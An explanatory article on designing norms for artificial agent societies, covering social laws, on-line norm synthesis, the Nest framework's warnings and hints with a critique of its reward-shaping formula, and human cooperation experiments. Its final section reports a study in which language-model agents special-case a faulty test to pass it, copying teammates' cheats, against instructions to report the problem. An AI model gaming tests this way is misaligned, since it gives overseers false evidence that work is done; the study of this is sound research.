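# Designing norms for societies of artificial agents: soft signals, rule inference and consensus among stakeholders

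## What does it mean to design a norm for artificial agents?

A multi-agent system is a computer system made up of several agents, which are programs or robots that perceive their surroundings, pursue goals and act for some time without a person controlling them. When agents share an environment for long enough that each one's behaviour keeps affecting the others, researchers often call the group an agent society. Robots on one warehouse floor form such a society, and so do trading programs in one market. They get in each other's way, and sometimes one needs another's help to finish its task. People handle both problems partly through norms, which are shared rules about what one must, may or must not do. Computer scientists have applied the idea to machines since at least the early 1990s.

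Much of their work describes how common behaviour arises among agents that nobody has given a rule. The designer of a norm instead starts with the kind of society they want, such as one without collisions, and chooses rules, or the means by which rules spread, to produce it.

The example here is a simulated orchard from *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), built from parts of Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent test environments. Agents move around a grid and earn reward by eating apples. Apples regrow faster where other apples still hang nearby, so a patch stripped bare recovers slowly. A river beside the orchard gets dirtier over time unless agents clean it, and the dirt also slows regrowth. Cleaning takes effort and earns the cleaner no apples. Coloured markings divide the ground into territories, but they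 have no physical effect, so agents can enter a neighbour's plot and eat there. If every agent looks only to its own harvest, the trees will probably end up bare and the river filthy.

### The vocabulary of norms

A norm is a shared rule that requires, forbids or permits behaviour in given circumstances. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write a norm as a function ν of an agent's history, which consists of the states the agent has passed through and the actions it took in them. The function returns 0 if the history complies with the norm and 1 if it violates it. The set of norms in force in a society is its normative system.

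The function needs a history because a single action is often not enough to show whether an agent has violated a norm. "Do not enter a cell that holds apples in someone else's territory" is a prohibition, and an agent can break it in one step. An obligation takes longer to judge. In the orchard, an agent in the cleaner role that finds the river more than 30% polluted must have cleaned it within the next 20 steps. An observer who sees that agent eating an apple at step 12 cannot yet tell whether it has violated the norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add that the distinction between prohibitions and obligations is partly a matter of convenience, since either can be rewritten as the other by negating its effect.

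A permission allows an action without requiring it. Formal systems differ in which of these types they include. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2024) use only permissions and prohibitions in *Multi-user Norm Consensus*, which concerns devices that serve several people at once. They leave out obligations because, as they rightly argue, people finding an action appropriate is not enough to conclude that the agent ought to perform it. If every owner in the orchard is happy for others to pick along the riverbank, that does not give anyone a duty to pick there.

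A sanction is a reward or punishment that one agent gives another for behaviour it has observed. Many writers use sanctions to distinguish norms from conventions. Drivers keep to the same side of the road largely because everyone gains by doing what the others do, whereas an orchard agent gains by trespassing and needs some other reason to stay out. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of human norms to artificial agents. In this account, people follow a social norm because they expect enough others to follow it, and because they expect others to think that they should follow it too, and perhaps to punish them if they don't.

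Simple learning agents don't hold such expectations explicitly, so simulation researchers usually measure behaviour instead. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, count a norm as having emerged once more than 90% of agents behave the same way in the same circumstances. This threshold is easy to apply, but it ignores why the agents behave that way. If 95 of 100 orchard agents stay out of others' plots only because their own trees happen to be full, the society meets the threshold but may fall below it after one poor harvest.

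### Rewards, Q-learning and Markov games

Many agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning. After each action, the agent receives a number called a reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, to collect more reward over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

Q-learning is a simple method of this kind. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. When it has taken the action, received reward r and landed in a new state s′, it corrects the estimate:

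Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent just experienced and what it expected, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose an orchard agent stands beside the last apple in a patch and values picking it at 0.5. Let α be 0.1, let γ be 0.9, and let the best option after picking be worth 0.2. The apple brings a reward of 1, so the bracket is 1 + 0.18 − 0.5 = 0.68 and the estimate rises to 0.568. Now suppose a neighbour sees the theft and imposes a fine of 1. The net reward is 0, the bracket becomes −0.32, and the estimate falls to 0.468. After enough fines, the agent will value picking the last apple less than walking on. Nobody has told it a rule, and the sanction has affected it only through r. A designer who wants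 a warning or a frown to affect such an agent therefore has to choose a numerical value for it.

A Markov game is the usual model for several agents whose actions jointly affect what happens next. It has a set of states, and in each state s every agent i chooses an action a_i. A transition function T gives the probabilities of the next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and each agent has its own reward function R_i. The orchard is difficult because these reward functions are separate. Cleaning the river lowers the cleaner's immediate reward and raises everyone's later harvest, so an agent that learns only from R_i has little incentive to clean it.

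### Describing how norms arise

Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019), in *Norm emergence in multiagent systems*, distinguish between top-down norms, which an authority sets, and bottom-up norms, which emerge among the agents themselves. Most descriptive research concerns bottom-up norms. The researcher sets up a population, lets it interact and observes which behaviour prevails. The tee-shirt game, which Morales (2015) treats as a paradigm in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems*, is a minimal example of this method. Each agent starts in a randomly assigned red or blue shirt. In each round, the agents meet in pairs, see each other's colour and choose what to wear next based on their memory of past encounters. After some rounds, they should all be wearing the same colour, although no agent sees the whole population.

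In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) place agents on a grid or a network and give each agent one of two behavioural states. An ordinary agent adopts the state it has seen more often among its neighbours over the current step and a fixed number of remembered steps. A committed minority moves around and never changes its state. Earlier research estimated that around 20–30% of agents must be committed to overturn a convention. In many of the new simulations, though, the minority always won if the run lasted long enough, so the researchers studied how long the change takes and found that the minority's mobility speeds it up most. They also cite experiments in which populations of language-model agents formed conventions spontaneously, so conventions can emerge among agents less simplified than these.

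Shymanski and colleagues call what they model a convention because their agents have no explicit rules and no sanctions. They place it in research on how norms emerge, which they distinguish from research that treats norms as explicit prescriptions for agents to reason about.

The line between describing and designing is not perfectly sharp. Someone who used these results to place a wandering, committed minority in a real population would be designing. But the two states in the model are just labels, 0 and 1, and the model gives no basis for judging which would be better for a society.

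### Social laws and on-line synthesis

Design in the full sense goes back at least to Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. One project they had in mind was to fill a Stanford building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could foresee every encounter between robots, and robots that negotiated at every meeting would spend most of their time negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed fixing some rules in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

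How much such a rule hinders the agents depends on how well it is designed. Shoham and Tennenholtz studied this for robots on a grid of n by n points. Their simplest traffic law sends every robot round the whole grid on one snaking circuit. This rules out collisions even if the robots are blind, but a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach a neighbouring point. A more elaborate law assumes that robots can sense their immediate neighbours. It lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to the first robot to arrive, and adds special rules for movement inside the blocks. As long as there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a journey that would take t steps on an empty grid then takes at most about t + 2n, so a journey of n steps becomes at most about three times as long.

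Shoham and Tennenholtz's general definition treats a social law as a set of prohibitions, each pairing an action with a condition under which it is forbidden. A useful law lets every agent plan a route between any two of a set of important states and be sure of arriving, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. Stricter laws make the other agents more predictable but leave each agent fewer moves. For example, a ban on all picking in the orchard would end every quarrel but leave everyone to starve. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every large system, but they also identified restricted cases that are tractable.

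When several useful laws exist, the designer has to choose one. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposed two criteria, minimality, which means constraining the agents as little as possible, and simplicity, which means keeping the rules easy to reason about. Obedience is a deeper difficulty. Tennenholtz (1998) observed that the theory assumes agents will follow the designer's law, and that some laws may be irrational to follow when agents have different designers.

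Laws fixed in advance also require the designer to know what situations can occur. The designer can't know this in an open system, where agents from unknown makers come and go. *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem with IRON, a program that monitors a running society and writes rules when things go wrong. The test case was a simulated road junction on a 19 by 19 grid, with three new cars entering at every time step. When two cars collide, IRON examines the situation just before the crash and creates a norm to prevent a repeat, for instance that a car must stop if it sees another on its left heading across its path.

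IRON then grades each norm on effectiveness (how often obeying it avoids a collision) and necessity (how often breaking it causes one). The grades are running averages that IRON updates after each new experience, much as a Q-learner updates its estimates. When cars obey a norm, a collision counts five times as much as a safe outcome, so a norm obeyed ten times with one collision scores 9 / (9 + 5), or about 0.64, for that round. IRON drops norms that score badly and merges good ones into more general rules.

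In one typical run, the first collision came at tick 13 and the last new norm at tick 3,215. By tick 3,349 IRON had reduced its rules to four norms, having tried 16 of 125 possible norms. The cars took about 27 ticks on average to cross the junction, compared with 46 with simulated traffic lights and 19 on an empty road. Morales and colleagues also made cars break the rules at random. IRON settled on a stable normative system in every run with violation rates up to 50%, less often as the rate rose above that, and never beyond 80%. Some disobedience even helps, because IRON can score a norm's necessity only when cars violate it, so without violations it could not identify pointless rules.

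### Where a designer can act

In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, Alqithami (2025) groups several recent papers as a shift from descriptive to constructive work on norms. They include the papers by Tzeng, Oldenburg and Serramia and their co-authors, a system by Ren and colleagues in which large language models write norms for a simulated town, and a method by Woodgate and colleagues that steers emerging norms towards lower inequality. The grouping is useful, but "shift" is probably too strong for the field as a whole, because Shoham and Tennenholtz were writing traffic laws three decades earlier. The word fits research on norm emergence better, where designers have begun to intervene in processes they used to watch.

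In the orchard, a designer could start with the signals that agents send each other about behaviour. A fine comes after the apple is gone, and the offender loses something every time. A warning can come before the next offence and involves a much smaller loss, if the receiver can use it. For this reason, Nest, the framework of Tzeng and colleagues, adds warnings and hints to punishment.

The designer could also work on how newcomers learn the rules. An agent that learns only from its own fines has to break a rule, probably many times, to discover it. But existing members already follow the rules where newcomers can see them, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan have newcomers infer the norms from what others do and avoid doing.

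The content of the rules still has to be decided, because better signals or faster learning will spread a bad rule as readily as a good one. IRON's designers had to supply a function that recognises conflicts, which was fairly easy because a conflict at a road junction is a collision. Serramia and colleagues begin instead with a care robot in the common room of a nursing home, where some residents like music and others want quiet. No sensor can detect which norm is right there, so they compute norms from the residents' stated preferences.

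## How can a warning or a hint change what an agent does?

A fine directly lowers a Q-learning agent's reward. A warning or a cold look does not, so it can affect the agent only if the agent connects it with a loss that may come later. In Nest, Tzeng and colleagues make that connection by turning each signal into a small extra reward. They test this in a simulated epidemic where agents who look ill are supposed to stay out of public places.

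### Warnings without words

A speech act is something a person does by communicating, such as promising, warning or appointing someone to a post. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* sets out the standard account, which separates the content of such an act from its force. A speaker can mean "You'll end up in quarantine" as a prediction, a warning or a threat. The content is the same in each case, and the words alone don't settle which force is meant. People can also perform speech acts without words. A gesture or a menacing face can serve as a warning, so by this standard a cold look can be communication in the full sense. Someone who talks into a microphone just to test it, however, has not performed a speech act.

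Not every cold look counts as a warning, though. If you ask whether I can pass the salt, your question is also a request only if you intend it as one and I can work out that intention. Usually I can, because a request is the best explanation of why you asked. A man who edges away from a coughing stranger because his train is leaving hasn't warned her of anything, even if she thinks he has. Bertolet took a stricter view in 1994, arguing that supposed indirect speech acts merely indicate the speaker's state of mind. The designer of a learning agent can probably ignore that dispute, since evidence that others disapprove is useful whether or not they meant to provide it.

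You can warn someone just by saying "I warn you", but you can't deter them just by saying so. Deterrence is an effect that a warning may or may not have on the listener, which the philosopher J. L. Austin called a perlocution. The designer of an artificial society mostly cares about this effect, and has to build the mechanism by which a warning deters.

### Sanctions, tells and hints

Tzeng and colleagues explain their three kinds of signal with the example of Becka, a woman who goes to a café despite having COVID-19 symptoms.

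Alice notices Becka's symptoms and reports her, and the authorities sanction Becka by making her quarantine. In the simulation, a sanction takes 1 unit of reward from the offender and forces it to stay home for the next few time steps.

Charlie is worried about his own safety, so he tells Becka that people who wander around in public with symptoms will have to quarantine. This is a tell, which names both the behaviour and its likely consequence. Nest represents it as a conditional with a sender and a receiver, in which punishment follows if the receiver looks critically ill and is in the café.

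David turns cold when Becka is near. He mentions neither her symptoms nor quarantine, so she has to infer what he means. She decides that he disapproves of her being out, feels guilty and starts to worry that somebody will report her. David's coldness is a hint, which Tzeng and colleagues define as an indirect clue that one agent expresses towards another to guide its behaviour. This definition includes the intention that speech-act theorists require. Tzeng and colleagues also point out that Becka may be wrong to think David's coldness was about her.

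Their simulated agents never face that problem, because they can all interpret one another's communications and every communication is honest. This is a large simplification, especially for hints. Tzeng acknowledges in her 2023 dissertation, *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence*, that recognising emotions is difficult and that people can use them to deceive. She defends the assumption of honesty by arguing that we would expect AI systems to be honest with people. That expectation is reasonable for a care robot from a known maker, but less so for an open system where anyone can add an agent.

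### One round of the simulation

At each step, an agent has a goal (to rest, hike, shop or get vaccinated) and chooses whether to stay at home or visit the park, the café or the clinic. Suppose Becka is one of these agents, and she is critically ill, wants to shop and goes to the café.

Once everyone has moved, agents in the same place observe one another and often misjudge each other's health. An observer recognises a critically ill agent as critical 60% of the time, but takes it for mildly ill 30% of the time and for healthy 10% of the time. Observers also mistake a healthy agent for an ill one 20% of the time. Tzeng and colleagues give the example of someone whose eyes are watering because of pepper.

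The observer then judges what it saw against a norm the designers supplied at the start: infected agents must not be in the park, the café or the clinic. Since nobody can see an infection directly, the observer applies the rule to anyone who looks mildly or critically ill. It can therefore send an honest signal and still be mistaken, so a healthy agent may get an unfriendly reception because it has watery eyes.

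Next, the observer signals or stays silent. In one version of the society, agents can punish or tell, and in another they can punish or hint. Agents in these societies receive no signal 62% of the time, so a visit to the café often has no social consequences.

If Becka receives a tell or a hint, she interprets it as advice about a possible punishment and converts it into an extra reward, which is negative in this case. She then adds this to her other gains and losses and updates her Q-value for visiting the café while ill. The learning rate is only 0.001, so one experience barely changes the estimate. The agents train for 100,000 steps.

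Everyone in the café can see Charlie's signal warning Becka, so other agents can also learn that going out while ill is risky, without having done it themselves. In a crowded café, agents could learn from one warning what would otherwise take many separate punishments to learn.

Nest probably spreads such lessons beyond the café. Tzeng and colleagues use the presence of bystanders to justify policy parameter sharing, in which agents pool their experience to train a common policy. A warning to Becka can therefore also change the behaviour of agents who were at home at the time. Parameter sharing makes training more efficient, but agents that learned separately would probably take longer to settle on a norm.

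### Turning a signal into a reward

Reward shaping adds a supplementary reward F to the environment's own reward r, so that the agent learns from r′ = r + F. Trainers normally use it to guide an agent towards something it would take a long time to find by itself. In Nest, the extra reward comes from tells and hints:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γκΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The potential Φ is a number for how good or bad a situation is, judged by the reward or punishment it may bring. The pair (s, a) is the agent's current state and action, (s′, a′) is the next pair, and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.9 in the simulation. κ is how certain the punishment is. A tell states the offence and the penalty, so its κ is 0.5. A hint leaves the receiver to guess them, so its κ is 0.3. Tzeng and colleagues chose these values empirically and report that the trends in their results hold when the parameters change.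 Because κ depends only on the kind of signal, an agent can't learn to believe Charlie more than someone whose warnings never come true.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Φ depends only on the state. It is −1 for being ill in the café, which matches the penalty for a sanction, and 0 for being at home. When Becka goes from home to the café after a tell, F is 0.9 × 0.5 × (−1) − 0, or −0.45. After a hint, it is 0.9 × 0.3 × (−1) − 0, or −0.27. Entering the café now carries a penalty even if nobody punishes her, and the penalty is larger when the warning was explicit.

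That may not be enough to keep her at home. Reaching her goal of shopping is worth 1. If nothing of value came afterwards, her Q-value for going would settle at 1 without any signal, at 0.55 with the tell and at 0.73 with the hint. The tell would then change her choice only if she had an alternative worth between 0.55 and 1.

This calculation treats hints only as information, but Tzeng and colleagues write that they also act as a form of sanctioning. Their reward table includes a loss of 0.5 from outside the agent for a norm violation and another 0.5 from within it, which seem to represent other agents' disapproval and the agent's own guilt. If both apply, Becka loses 1.27 on entry after a hint, nearly three times as much as after a tell. A hint in Nest therefore gives less certain information about quarantine than a tell does, but it is also unpleasant in itself.

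### Why shaping normally leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can fail to produce the behaviour they were meant to encourage. Suppose a designer wants orchard agents to clean the river and gives them a bonus for every step towards it. If stepping away carries no penalty, an agent can collect bonuses forever by walking back and forth, and it may never clean anything.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a shaping reward never changes which policy is best if the reward is a difference of potentials, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With such a reward, the agent gains when it moves to a better state but loses that gain when it leaves. They also proved that no other kind of added reward has this guarantee in general. Some other rewards will be harmless in some environments, but a designer would need to know more about the environment to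 be sure.

The proof that the best policy stays the same depends on a sum in which almost everything cancels. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term, so they cancel. If the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This depends only on where the agent started, so shaping changes the total for every policy by the same amount.

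Becka's trip is a small example of this. With ordinary shaping, she gets a penalty of 0.9 for entering the café. Leaving it for home gives her a reward of 0 − (−1) = 1, which is worth 0.9 when discounted by one step, so the two cancel out. The shaping can still help her learn, because the penalty comes first and makes the café look worse while she is exploring.

Nest's potential can depend on the agent's action as well as its state. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) extended shaping to this case. One of its methods, look-ahead advice, uses γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), which is Nest's formula without κ. The other terms in the sum still cancel, but the remaining term, −Φ(s, a), now depends on the first action, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values when it chooses an action. Tzeng and colleagues also describe a tell or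 hint as look-ahead advice. They write that an agent maximises its "actual and possible payoff", which might include this correction, but they don't state it explicitly.

### What happens when κ is on only one side

In Nest's formula, κ multiplies the potential of the state that the agent enters but not the potential of the state it leaves. Becka therefore gets a reduced penalty for entering the café and the full reward for leaving it. The table gives the extra reward for each kind of step and the total for a visit in which she enters and then leaves at the next step, with γ = 0.9 and Φ = −1 in the café.

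| | Ordinary shaping | After a tell (κ = 0.5) | After a hint (κ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the café | −0.90 | −0.45 | −0.27 |
| Staying one more step | +0.10 | +0.55 | +0.73 |
| Leaving for home | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Short visit, discounted to the time of entry | 0 | +0.45 | +0.63 |

After a warning, the shaping reward makes a visit to the café more attractive overall. The gain is γ(1 − κ), which grows as the signal gets weaker. If κ were 0, meaning that the signal carried no reliable information about punishment, the gain would be 0.9.

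Rearranging the formula shows where the gain comes from:

F = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] − γ(1 − κ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping, which cancels over time, but the rest does not cancel. When Φ(s′) is −1, the rest adds γ(1 − κ) for every step that ends in the forbidden place, so a long visit earns more reward than a short one. Approval has the opposite problem. If a tell gives staying at home a potential of +1, Becka gains 0.45 on arriving there and then loses 0.55 for each further step she stays.

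All of this follows from the formula as Tzeng and colleagues print it, but the program they ran may have worked differently. An isolated misprint looks unlikely, because κ is in the same place in two other sources. One is the dissertation's chapter on Ness, an earlier version of Nest. The other is *Human Centricity and Norm Awareness in Cognitive Systems* (Tzeng, 2023), the slides for her thesis defence, which cite Ng and colleagues for reward shaping. The appendix to the Nest paper lists the values of κ, γ and the learning rate and links to a code repository, but it doesn't show how the program computes the potential of the state an agent is leaving. The whole problem depends on that term. If the program sets it to zero, for example, the refund disappears.

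The simulated agents did learn to stay at home when infected, so whatever the program computed can't have prevented this. Even the printed formula might allow it. In the society with hints, disapproval and guilt together would lower an ill agent's reward by 1 per visit, which is more than the 0.63 it gains from the shaping, and the agent also risks quarantine. But if the program did use the printed formula, the agents would be isolating in spite of the shaping reward, and the experiment would provide little evidence about whether the information in a hint helps.

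The two obvious repairs would give warnings different purposes. One is to put κ on both terms, so that F = κ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]. Becka then loses 0.45 when she enters after a tell and gets back 0.5 when she leaves, which discounts to 0.45. A tell can make her learn faster, but it can't change which policy is best for her, at least while the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. This suits a warning of a real threat. Quarantine already makes the café a bad choice, and the tell helps her learn that without going through quarantine. If nobody ever carries out the punishment, the warning has no lasting effect on what is best for her.

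The other repair is to drop the refund and charge γκ for every step that ends in the café. A warning alone could then keep ill agents at home, even with no punishment behind it. But a dishonest agent could also clear the café of healthy customers by falsely warning them that they will be punished for going in.

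## Do soft signals establish norms faster than punishment alone?

Tzeng and colleagues conclude that soft signals do establish norms faster. They simulated an epidemic in five societies and report that the one with hints adopted self-isolation soonest and ended up healthiest. The difference in health is very large, but the evidence on speed is weak, and something other than the softness of the signals may explain both results.

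### Five societies in the same epidemic

Each society has 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, and runs for 2,000 steps. Results are averaged over 20 runs. Agents in the PRIMITIVE society don't react to one another. In PENALTY, healthy agents can force those who look ill into quarantine. The other three societies replace about half of these punishments with another signal. TELL uses an explicit warning. EMOTE uses an expression of emotion, which immediately reduces the receiver's reward but doesn't lead it to expect punishment later. The last society, which has the same name as the whole framework, Nest, uses a hint, which both reduces the receiver's reward immediately and leads it to expect punishment later.

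| | PRIMITIVE | PENALTY | EMOTE | TELL | Nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy agents (%) | 46.3 | 77.6 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 97.5 |
| Infected agents (%) | 13.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Dead agents (%) | 41.0 | 19.8 | 29.1 | 20.8 | 2.1 |
| Vaccinated agents (%) | 82.4 | 36.7 | 32.7 | 35.3 | 93.6 |
| Share of infected agents at home | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Average goal satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

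Nest does best on every row. Tzeng and colleagues measure the size of its advantage with Glass's Δ, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of one of the groups. They call 0.8 or more a large effect. Between Nest and PENALTY, Δ is 3.2 for healthy agents, 3.0 for goal satisfaction and 16.2 for vaccination, but only 0.29, a small effect, for the share of infected agents who stay at home.

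That last measure is closest to the norm itself. By the 90% threshold, self-isolation became a norm in every society except PRIMITIVE, so punishment alone was enough. Hints raised compliance from 96% to 99%. This may still matter in an epidemic where each risky contact has an 80% chance of passing on the disease, since the share of infected agents out in public falls from 4% to 1%.

The claim about speed rests on plotted curves. Tzeng and colleagues write that Nest and EMOTE cross the 90% line before the others, but they give no number of steps and no statistical test of the difference. They call Nest the fastest but cite 0.99, which is its final level of isolation. They also don't say how the 2,000-step runs relate to the 100,000 steps of training. If the plotted runs come after training, the curves show how quickly a trained society settles down, not how quickly its agents learn a norm.

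### Why so few agents got vaccinated

Nest has about 20 more healthy agents per hundred than PENALTY, and nearly 18 of those 20 would have died under PENALTY. Vaccination lowers the risk of both catching the disease and getting worse, so Nest's higher vaccination rate (94% versus 37%) probably explains more of the difference than its three extra points of isolation.

In PRIMITIVE, 82% of agents get the vaccine without any social pressure, but agents in PENALTY avoid it. A likely reason is that the designers' prohibition covers the clinic as well as the park and the café. Observers mistake a healthy agent for mildly ill 10% of the time and for critically ill another 10%, and they punish those two conditions at rates of 50% and 80%. If the rates apply to what observers believe, a healthy agent who visits the clinic runs a 13% risk of quarantine from each observer it meets. Agents could then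 learn to avoid the clinic, the one place that would protect them. This is an inference from the set-up, and Tzeng and colleagues didn't test it.

It also explains only half of the pattern. Nest has the same prohibition and uses forced quarantine at the same rate as TELL and EMOTE. Nest's hints combine the immediate loss in EMOTE with the forecast of punishment in TELL, yet Nest reaches 94% vaccinated while neither of the others gets above 36%. The printed shaping formula implies a refund for leaving a forbidden place, which could make trips to the clinic attractive in Nest, but then TELL should show some of the same benefit, and it doesn't. Without a simulation that exempts the clinic from the prohibition, it is hard to know how much of Nest's advantage would remain.

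### Is a hint really the softer signal?

Tzeng and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by keeping the amount of communication equal. In all four societies that use signals, agents send one in 38% of cases. The signals don't weigh the same, however. A punishment has a weight of 1 and a tell a weight of 0.5. An expression of emotion also has 0.5. A hint has 0.5 at once and another 0.3 as a forecast, or 0.8 in total. Read literally, the published weights give these averages per case:

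- PENALTY: 0.38 × 1 = 0.38
- TELL and EMOTE: 0.20 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.29
- Nest: 0.20 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.344

So a hint in this experiment is a stronger signal than a tell, and Nest may beat TELL partly because it puts more pressure on its agents. Pressure can't fully explain the results, since PENALTY applies the most and does much worse than Nest. The cleanest comparison is between Nest and EMOTE, which Tzeng and colleagues describe as Nest without the shaping reward. Adding the forecast raised the share of healthy agents from 67% to 97.5%, but the forecast depends on the doubtful formula. A better test would add a society where warnings come with open disapproval, and another where hints convey information but don't hurt.

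EMOTE's results make it hard to generalize about the benefits of soft signals. It does worse than PENALTY on every row of the table, so replacing nearly half of the punishments with cold looks seems to have led to more deaths. According to one caption in the paper, EMOTE had fewer deaths than the other baselines, but the results table contradicts this. TELL nearly matches PENALTY while punishing about half as often. That may be the experiment's most useful result for a designer who wants to limit punishment, although Tzeng and colleagues give it little attention.

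All the signalling societies start with the prohibition, so the experiment is mostly about how to enforce a known rule. Vaccination is the exception, because nobody told the agents to get vaccinated. More than 90% of agents did so only in Nest.

### Students who could punish, write or do both

In experiments with people, researchers don't have to decide in advance how much a message matters to its receiver. Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, put 144 students in Valencia into fixed groups of four for 30 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each student received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each member of the group, so contributing one cost the giver a net 0.6 but brought the group 1.6 in total. The group earned most if everyone contributed everything, but each member earned more by keeping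 tokens.

The first and last ten rounds were the same for all groups. In the middle ten, a third of the groups could punish, paying 1 token for every 3 they took away. Another third could send free messages saying how much one should contribute and giving one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was the right thing to do, or that there would be consequences otherwise. The rest could do both.

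Messages worked faster than punishment, though the evidence for this is weak: in rounds 11–15, students who could only write messages contributed more than students who could only punish (p = 0.083). By rounds 16–20 that lead had gone, and average contributions were 9.90 tokens with messages alone, 10.65 with punishment alone and 14.46 with both. Groups that had both also punished less than the punishment-only groups, sending an average of 0.16 punishment points compared with 1.24, and earned 31% more over the ten rounds. After the researchers removed both powers for the final ten rounds, these groups still contributed 9.08 tokens, compared with 5.05 for the groups that had only written messages and 3.75 for those that had only punished.

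Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that people learn what the norm is from messages and keep following it because of punishment. Students who could only send messages soon saw others ignore the stated amount and stopped paying it themselves. When students could only punish each other, they had to work out from their losses what the others wanted.

This supports TELL's mixture of warnings and punishment better than it supports hints, but the match is loose. The third reason, about consequences, is closest to a tell, but students who had both powers mostly chose the first, about the common benefit. A stated amount and a reason to pay it seem to have helped them. Nest's agents, however, already have the rule, so they can learn from a signal only what may happen if they break it.

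Andrighetto and colleagues also simulated the same game with artificial agents. Each agent has an individual drive, which favours whatever has earned the most, and a normative drive, which grows as the agent sees others follow, state or enforce the norm. The simulation reproduced the main pattern, although cooperation collapsed faster than among the students once punishment and messages stopped. Because the modellers built in the normative drive, the match shows that these two drives could produce the students' behaviour, but other mechanisms might too.

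*Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) repeated part of the experiment in the same laboratory with 192 new students and added a stage where people could punish again, for instance in revenge. In the middle rounds, groups without communication contributed 10.03 tokens and groups with norm messages contributed 15.03. Part of that gap is luck, because the groups with messages were already contributing more before the treatments began (11.14 tokens, compared with 8.44). This time messages did not reduce the use of punishment. Groups that could write only when they punished in return contributed just as much, 15.42 tokens, and often used those messages to ask for higher contributions.

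Other laboratories have had mixed results. Andrighetto and colleagues cite an experiment by Noussair and Tucker in which fines and disapproval ratings together raised cooperation, but the cost of the fines still reduced the group's earnings. They cite another by Janssen and colleagues in which cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment. The finding that messages raise contributions therefore looks fairly solid, but there is weaker support for the finding that they make punishment cheap.

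Punishment can also lose its value as a signal. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid bystanders to punish and found that the people these bystanders punished later contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that once punishers profit, their targets can no longer read the punishment as evidence of a norm.

### Warnings and fines among language-model agents

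Agents built on large language models can read a warning as text, so the designer doesn't have to convert it into a number. Several experiments from 2026 test how such agents react to approval, disapproval and news of punishment, though none compares the same five kinds of society as the Nest experiment.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which every correct solution failed one faulty test. Their instructions forbade code that special-cased the test and told them to report the problem if they couldn't finish the task properly. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

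Marking the cheat as rejected gave little protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record still cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. One probable reason is that a rejected cheat still shows everyone code that passes the test. By contrast, a public rebuke in Nest can't teach anyone how to break the rule, because agents like Becka already know how to walk to a café.

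Plain warnings did much better if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. When the record had no labels, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In a similar experiment, one warning reduced the number from 61 to 12 out of 80, and a second reduced it to 2. When the warning came after the cheat had been marked as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% were cheating in networks where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where honest agents posted warnings.

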